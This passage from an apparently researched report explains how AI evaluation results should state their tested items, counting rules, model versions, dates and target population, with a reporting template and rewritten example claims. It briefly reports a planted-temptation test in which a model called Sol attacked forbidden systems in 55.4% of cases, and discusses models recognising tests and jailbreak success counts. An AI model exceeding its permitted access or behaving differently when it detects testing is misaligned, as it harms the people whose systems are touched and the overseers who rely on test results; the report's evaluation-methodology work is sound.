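| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The hard sets showed the right direction of change in all three areas but exaggerated the improvement in two. This would be expected if OpenAI had picked conversations that the earlier version handled badly, but the measurements also differ in other ways. For example, the suicide figures include the effect of additional safeguards in the product.

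### Where real traffic falls short

Real traffic is the best evidence about common harms because it contains the requests users actually make, in the proportions they make them. Models are also less likely to take it for a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real conversations from tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in every group of traditional evaluations.

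Reports also need to define "real traffic". Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests that came through other companies' software. People who discuss something sensitive may be more likely to use a temporary chat or refuse permission. If so, the measured rates would be too low for some harms.

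Traffic also changes over time. In many categories, the rate of bad replies varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the product rather than from users. Still, a developer that compares a new model's rate in March with the old model's rate in December may be measuring a change in what people ask. Replaying the same conversations with both models avoids this problem, but it can't include requests that people will make only once they know what the new model can do.

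Constructed tests are better for severe, rare harms. A developer shouldn't wait for a real attempt to build a biological weapon before finding out how its model responds, and a random sample of conversations would probably contain no such attempt. A few hundred prompts written by experts can reveal a dangerous weakness, and so can planted temptations. Sol's 55.4% was enough to show that OpenAI had a problem to fix, although it does not mean that Sol attacks forbidden systems in half of its work.

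Outsiders also lack access to the traffic, which is private. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that participants agreed to make public. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they correctly identified the safer of two models 64% of the time. That is accurate enough for an outside auditor to make a rough check, but not to settle a close comparison.

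A hospital manager would learn little about patients' messages from either source, because both consist mostly of general chat. If the hospital already runs a chatbot and has permission to use its logs, it could replay a random sample of past conversations with each model it is considering. A few thousand conversations would be enough to compare how often the models refuse ordinary medical questions.

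## Conventions for stating the population

Testers have to state the tested set, the counting rule and the date, because a reader can't recover them from a percentage alone. Several groups have drawn up standards for this, and although each standard leaves something out, a writer can combine them into a short template.

### What the standards ask about the test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how developers should report tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. One requires developers to state how many items the model attempted and, if they used only part of a longer test, to give its full length and explain how they chose the part. The explanation matters because a model that gets half of the hardest questions right may be more capable than one that gets two thirds of the whole test right.

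McCaslin and colleagues don't count facts that a developer has published elsewhere toward the score, because they want readers to find everything in one document. Under a similar rule for coding tests, OpenAI would have had to repeat its note about the 23 missing tasks each time it cited GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified.

Other criteria cover the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and the grader. If people graded the replies, developers should describe the graders and report how often they agreed. If a language model graded them, developers should state whether anyone compared its verdicts with those of people or another automatic grader.

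Developers should also state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one example, science undergraduates score 60% on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. A model that scored lower would very probably lack expert skill, because the questions are easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence that a model has the skill.

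STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a test with badly chosen questions can satisfy every criterion as long as the report gives readers enough information to see that the choice was bad.

Reuel and colleagues address a different problem, that one benchmark name may cover several sets of items. Their format, Evaluation Cards, gives each score a five-level path. They illustrate this with the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH.

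| Level | What it identifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of items with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

MATH has 5,000 test problems, and MATH-500 is a selection of 500 of them, so a reader who sees only "MATH" may assume the wrong set. The metric can include the counting rule, as in "pass@1", which means success on a single attempt. But the dataset name and metric describe only the test, not the wider population, if any, that the score is supposed to represent.

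The strictest advice on versions and dates comes from *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), which includes a sample checklist for people who write, review or read research on language models. Researchers can use closed models only through the developer's servers, and developers change these models, sometimes without announcing it, and eventually withdraw them. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that findings about closed models reliably apply only to "the specific executions of the specific instances" that the researchers tested. Stating the version and date does not make a finding apply to later versions, but readers can use them to tell when they should definitely not assume that the model still behaves the same way.

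A chat product may contain hidden instructions, filters and web search as well as a language model, and outsiders can't separate the effects of these parts. Testers who measure refusals in ChatGPT should report the result as a refusal rate for ChatGPT on the date of the test, not for the model inside it.

Stating the model versions and test dates is not enough without describing the test items. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 had become much worse within three months at telling whether a number is prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the original test was prime. The newer version had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime", so its score collapsed even though neither version could really do the task. The report could correctly have described the newer version as "wrong on most of 500 prime numbers", but calling it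 "worse at identifying primes" required a test that also included numbers that aren't prime.

### NIST AI 800-2 and the documents built on it

NIST AI 800-2 contains voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST announced the first public draft on January 30, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until March 31. It was apparently still a draft in early December, when the list of announcements from NIST's AI center included no final version. The newest item on the list, from November 24, was a request for comments on a different draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

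The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalize beyond what a benchmark was meant to cover, according to ExecutiveGov. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft also advises evaluators to consider reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and it treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

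The Princeton researchers support the advice on qualified claims but want it to go further. The draft presents the number of attempts per item mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. They think repeated attempts should be a basic requirement, because two systems with the same accuracy may fail in different ways. If a system always fails on the same tasks, users can avoid giving it those tasks, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time. The researchers also want writers to state whether a person will check the system's work, since an accuracy of 90% may be good enough with such checks but too low without them.

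The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its guidance on the NIST draft. It advises evaluators to define, before testing, what they are measuring and to acknowledge what the definition leaves out, because the definition limits the claims they can make. But the guidance excludes refusal tests and the interpretation of results, so it does not cover what an evaluator can claim by writing "most prompts were refused."

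### What the standards ask about the wider population

The best rules for naming a target population come from outside AI evaluation. In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a "constraints on generality" statement. In it, researchers would name the people, materials and procedures they expect the finding to apply to, and justify the choice. If another team repeats the study within those limits and gets a different result, that result counts against the original claim. Without the statement, the first team can always reply that the second used the wrong kind of participants.

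This is easy to apply to AI. The models correspond to the participants, the prompts to the materials, and the settings and number of attempts to the procedure. Others can then test a claim such as "we expect similar refusal rates on other English requests for weapon instructions, with this version and these settings."

REFORMS, a 2024 checklist by Kapoor and colleagues, is for research that uses machine learning to study something else, such as disease or civil war. It begins by asking which population or distribution the scientific claim is about. Near the end, it asks where the authors do not expect their findings to hold. Evaluation reports could use both questions unchanged.

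The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding, because it covers the quality of tests as well as their description. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results carry over to real conditions. But developers send their full model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, so the public may never see the evidence.

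### Results for each item

Even a well-described figure covers only the population that its writer chose. *Item-level data*, the record of what a model did on each item, lets readers calculate figures for other populations. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing the items, test conditions, replies and scores by default, wherever law and ethics allow. Every benchmark run already produces this record, but most testers discard it after calculating the average.

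OpenEval is a public collection built to show that this is practical. It contains more than 10.7 million replies from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. It stores the original item separately from the prompt the model received, because testers often add instructions or examples that can change the result.

Suppose the testers in the invented refusal test published all ten replies to each of their 500 prompts. A reader could then apply any rule for combining the replies. A hospital manager could count only the medical prompts. Someone who knew the mix of requests in another product could reweight the results to match it. But reweighting cannot make up for kinds of request that are missing from the 500 prompts.

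### Listing the conclusions a study does not support

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, used a different device in a 2025 experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 tasks in software projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Many readers would conclude that AI slows programmers down, so the researchers added a table of conclusions that their study did not support. In paraphrase, it contains:

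| Conclusion the study does not support | Reason |
|---|---|
| AI fails to speed up many or most software developers | The researchers do not claim that these developers and projects represent most software work |
| AI fails to speed up people in other fields | The study covered only software development |
| AI will not speed up these developers in the near future | AI has progressed a lot in recent years, and further progress is hard to predict |
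| No way of using existing AI would speed up these developers | Better prompts, better tools or training on the project's own code might help |

The table works well because it addresses conclusions that people were likely to draw and gives a specific reason against each. "Our results may not generalize" would also have been true, but readers would not have learned which generalizations to avoid. The table also separates the kinds of generalization, so readers can see that a study of a thousand typical developers would remove only the first of its four reasons.

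### Who follows these standards

Standards for describing tests have spread where someone could enforce them. McCaslin and colleagues report that machine-learning conferences have widely adopted reporting checklists, which require authors to describe their models, data and procedures. Reuel and colleagues observe that forms evaluators must fill in by hand have not been widely adopted, so they built a system that collects the facts from existing sources, but it could fill only 10.7% of the fields for the median benchmark.

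Most of the evidence for the newer standards is about consultation. McCaslin and colleagues got comments on STREAM from 23 experts, some of them at leading AI companies, and had five people use a late draft to score two model reports. This shows that people can use the criteria, but not that developers follow them. NIST's draft has had some influence, since an international network with ten members built on it. The EU code has the most formal support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to run and report tests in a certain way, so measuring uptake would require checking their reports.

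### A template

The next table combines these rules with the facts that earlier examples showed to be necessary.

| Part | What to state | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Count and total | How many items had the outcome, how many the testers ran, and the size of the full set if it was larger | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Item source and selection | Who wrote or collected the items, and how the testers chose them | McCaslin and colleagues, for part of a longer test |
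| Model version and settings | The exact version, how the testers reached it, its instructions, tools, reasoning effort and filters | McCaslin and colleagues; Michaelov and colleagues |
| Attempts and combining rule | How many times the testers tried each item, and how they combined different results | McCaslin and colleagues, for the number of runs |
| Grader | Who or what judged the replies, and how often it is wrong | McCaslin and colleagues |
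| Date | The days on which the test ran | Michaelov and colleagues |
| Target population | The wider set and the reason for thinking that the items represent it, or a statement that the testers claim none | REFORMS; Simons and colleagues |

The target population is the hardest part to write because testers have to defend the one they name. The strongest defense is that they drew the items from it at random. If they wrote the items themselves, they should normally claim no wider population, though they can still report that a failure is possible.

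For a claim about several models, the first two rows apply to the models as well as the items, so the testers should state how many models they ran and how they chose them.

### Three claims rewritten

**"Most prompts were refused."** This sentence doesn't identify the model, and the passive voice makes the omission easy to miss. The active voice requires a subject, as in "Rowan 2 refused most prompts". Replacing "most" with the count gives "Rowan 2 refused 350 of 500 prompts". (The model is invented, and the numbers come from the refusal test in the first section.)

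The total depends on the mix of prompts, so the testers should report the plainly harmful and the borderline ones separately. They then add the settings, attempts, grader and date. Finally, they have to decide whether they want to claim anything about users' requests. They wrote the prompts themselves, so they can't estimate a rate for users. The full version is:

> We sent Rowan 2 (version of March 2, 2026, default settings, no outside filter) 500 prompts that four members of our team wrote for this test. It refused 285 of the 300 we consider plainly harmful and 65 of the 200 we consider borderline. We sent each prompt once, through the developer's API, between March 9 and 13, 2026, and one of us classified every reply. We chose the mix of prompts, so the total of 350 refusals is not an estimate of how often Rowan 2 refuses users' requests.

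The headline version is:

> In March 2026, Rowan 2 refused 350 of 500 prompts that our team wrote to test it.

An editor who has to shorten the headline further can cut the date before cutting "that our team wrote", because without those words a hospital manager could think patients wrote the messages.

The word "tested" in **"All tested models failed"** limits the claim to the right models, but readers can easily miss it, and "failed" means nothing without a pass mark. In the invented electrocardiogram test, six models scored between 38% and 70%, and the pass mark was 75%. Suppose each model read the same 200 recordings, which the team had drawn at random from one hospital's 2025 recordings. The best model was then right on 140, ten fewer than it needed to pass.

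Because the sample was random, the team can also make a claim about all of the hospital's recordings from that year, though a weaker one than "all failed". The best model's 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%, which includes the pass mark, so that model might have passed on the full set. The second-best model scored 66%, with an upper limit of about 73%, and probably would have failed.

> Between January 12 and 16, 2026, we gave six models the same 200 electrocardiograms, drawn at random from one hospital's 2025 recordings. We used the models that our department already had access to, all released between March 2023 and February 2025. With default settings and one attempt per recording, they matched the diagnosis of two cardiologists on between 76 and 140 recordings. We had set the pass mark at 150 (75%). The best model's accuracy on all of the hospital's 2025 recordings could be as high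 as 76%, so we can't rule out that it would pass. We draw no conclusion about models released after February 2025.

> Six models released by February 2025 scored 38% to 70% on 200 electrocardiograms, below our pass mark of 75%.

The headline leaves out the interval, which is acceptable because it describes only the 200 recordings. This test would not support a headline saying that the models "cannot read electrocardiograms".

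A writer who reports that **"no failures were found"** also has to state what would have counted as a failure, how many chances there were to see one, and who was looking. Suppose a hospital tests a new model, Rowan 3, on 300 messages drawn at random from the 80,000 its patients sent in October, and finds no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, or about 800 of the 80,000 messages.

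> In November 2026 we drew 300 messages at random from the 80,000 that patients sent to our chatbot in October. Rowan 3 answered each one once, with the instructions and filters that the chatbot uses. Two pharmacists read every reply and found no dangerous advice about doses. If they missed none, we can be 95% confident that Rowan 3 would give such advice in reply to at most 1% of October's messages, or about 800. We did not test messages written to provoke bad advice.

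> Rowan 3 gave no dangerous dosing advice in reply to 300 random patient messages; the true rate could be as high as 1%.

If the pharmacists had written the 300 messages themselves, the team would have to remove the bound from both versions. The headline would become "Rowan 3 gave no dangerous dosing advice on 300 questions that our pharmacists wrote". This sounds more reassuring than the headline with the bound, although the evidence is weaker. To correct that impression, the full version should add that the team has no estimate for patients' messages.

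### Is it too long?

The full version of "most prompts were refused" has more than 90 words, compared with four in the original. A system card with 200 results can't include a paragraph that long for each one. But most results share a model, settings and dates, so the developer can state these once in a table at the start and note only the exceptions next to each figure. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them.

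The headline version is for abstracts, slides and press releases, which have no room for the full statement. It keeps the count, the total and the source of the items, because readers are most likely to assume the wrong population when these are missing.

The template doesn't stop other people from shortening the headline, as they did with OpenAI's 59.4%. "82 of the 138 audited tasks" might have been quoted in full more often, since anyone who quotes the count will probably include the total, but that is a guess.

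### Will anyone read it?

Readers soon stop noticing warnings that appear in every report. A developer could fill in the last row of the template with "results may not generalize to all settings" and copy the sentence into each new system card. A careless reviewer would accept it, even though it gives readers no information.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent token compliance by asking concrete questions, such as whether a report describes the question writers' experience in the field and whether someone independent reviewed the answers. They avoided asking whether a report describes how the developers made the test, because almost any sentence would satisfy that question.

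Writers can check a caveat by asking whether it would be equally true in a report on a different test. If so, it is probably boilerplate. By this standard, OpenAI's warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability is weak, while its note that Astra's hacking test had only two planted services is useful.

Most of the template is hard to fill with boilerplate because it requires numbers, names and dates, which differ from test to test. The exception is the statement about the target population, where a table like METR's may help because the writer has to think about what readers are likely to get wrong. The experiments on wording did not test whether such tables change what readers conclude.

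### What if the items must stay secret?

Testers often have good reasons to withhold their items. Questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one. Items that become public can also end up in training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk, which conflicts with the case for releasing item-level data.

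A developer can publish nearly everything in the template while keeping the items private. This includes the number of items, who wrote them, how the developer chose them, the model version, the attempts, the grader and the dates. The developer can also publish the result for each item, with a code and a subject in place of the text, so that readers can try other counting rules.

McCaslin and colleagues also recommend that developers publish at least one example, with dangerous details redacted, and state whether it is typical. Their sample answer includes a redacted question about modifying a pathogen, with a note that it ranks in the 54th percentile for difficulty. They also say developers can show an independent body, such as a government AI institute, any details too sensitive to publish, and include its confirmation in the report.

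Readers still can't check the testers' descriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues found the mild prompts in Chu and colleagues' "harmful" set only because they could read it. If the prompts had been secret, a report could have followed the template exactly and still called them plainly harmful. Outside confirmation solves this only if the outsiders read the items and judge whether the description fits, rather than just stating that they received the file.

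### What if nobody can define the population?

Nobody can list the requests that attackers will send next year or know how often they will send each one. Testers who write jailbreaks therefore have no target population to sample from, and the template lets them say so. They can report that 12 of 200 attacks worked without implying that 6% of future attacks will work.

Evaluators can often describe the people they are worried about, even if they can't describe the requests those people would make. STREAM requires a threat model, and one of its examples specifies a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. An expert can use this description to judge whether the test prompts resemble what such a group would ask, and to notice what is missing. The description can't support a percentage, because it doesn't give a probability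 for each prompt.

Saying "we claim no wider population" doesn't help the people who decide whether to release a model, because they need to know how it will respond to requests that no one has tested. Releasing the model means relying on some belief about those requests, whether or not anyone writes it down. The developer should state that belief and the reasons for it next to the release decision, separate from the test results. A developer that disclaims any wider population in the methods section but calls the model safe in the introduction has made the wider claim without defending it.
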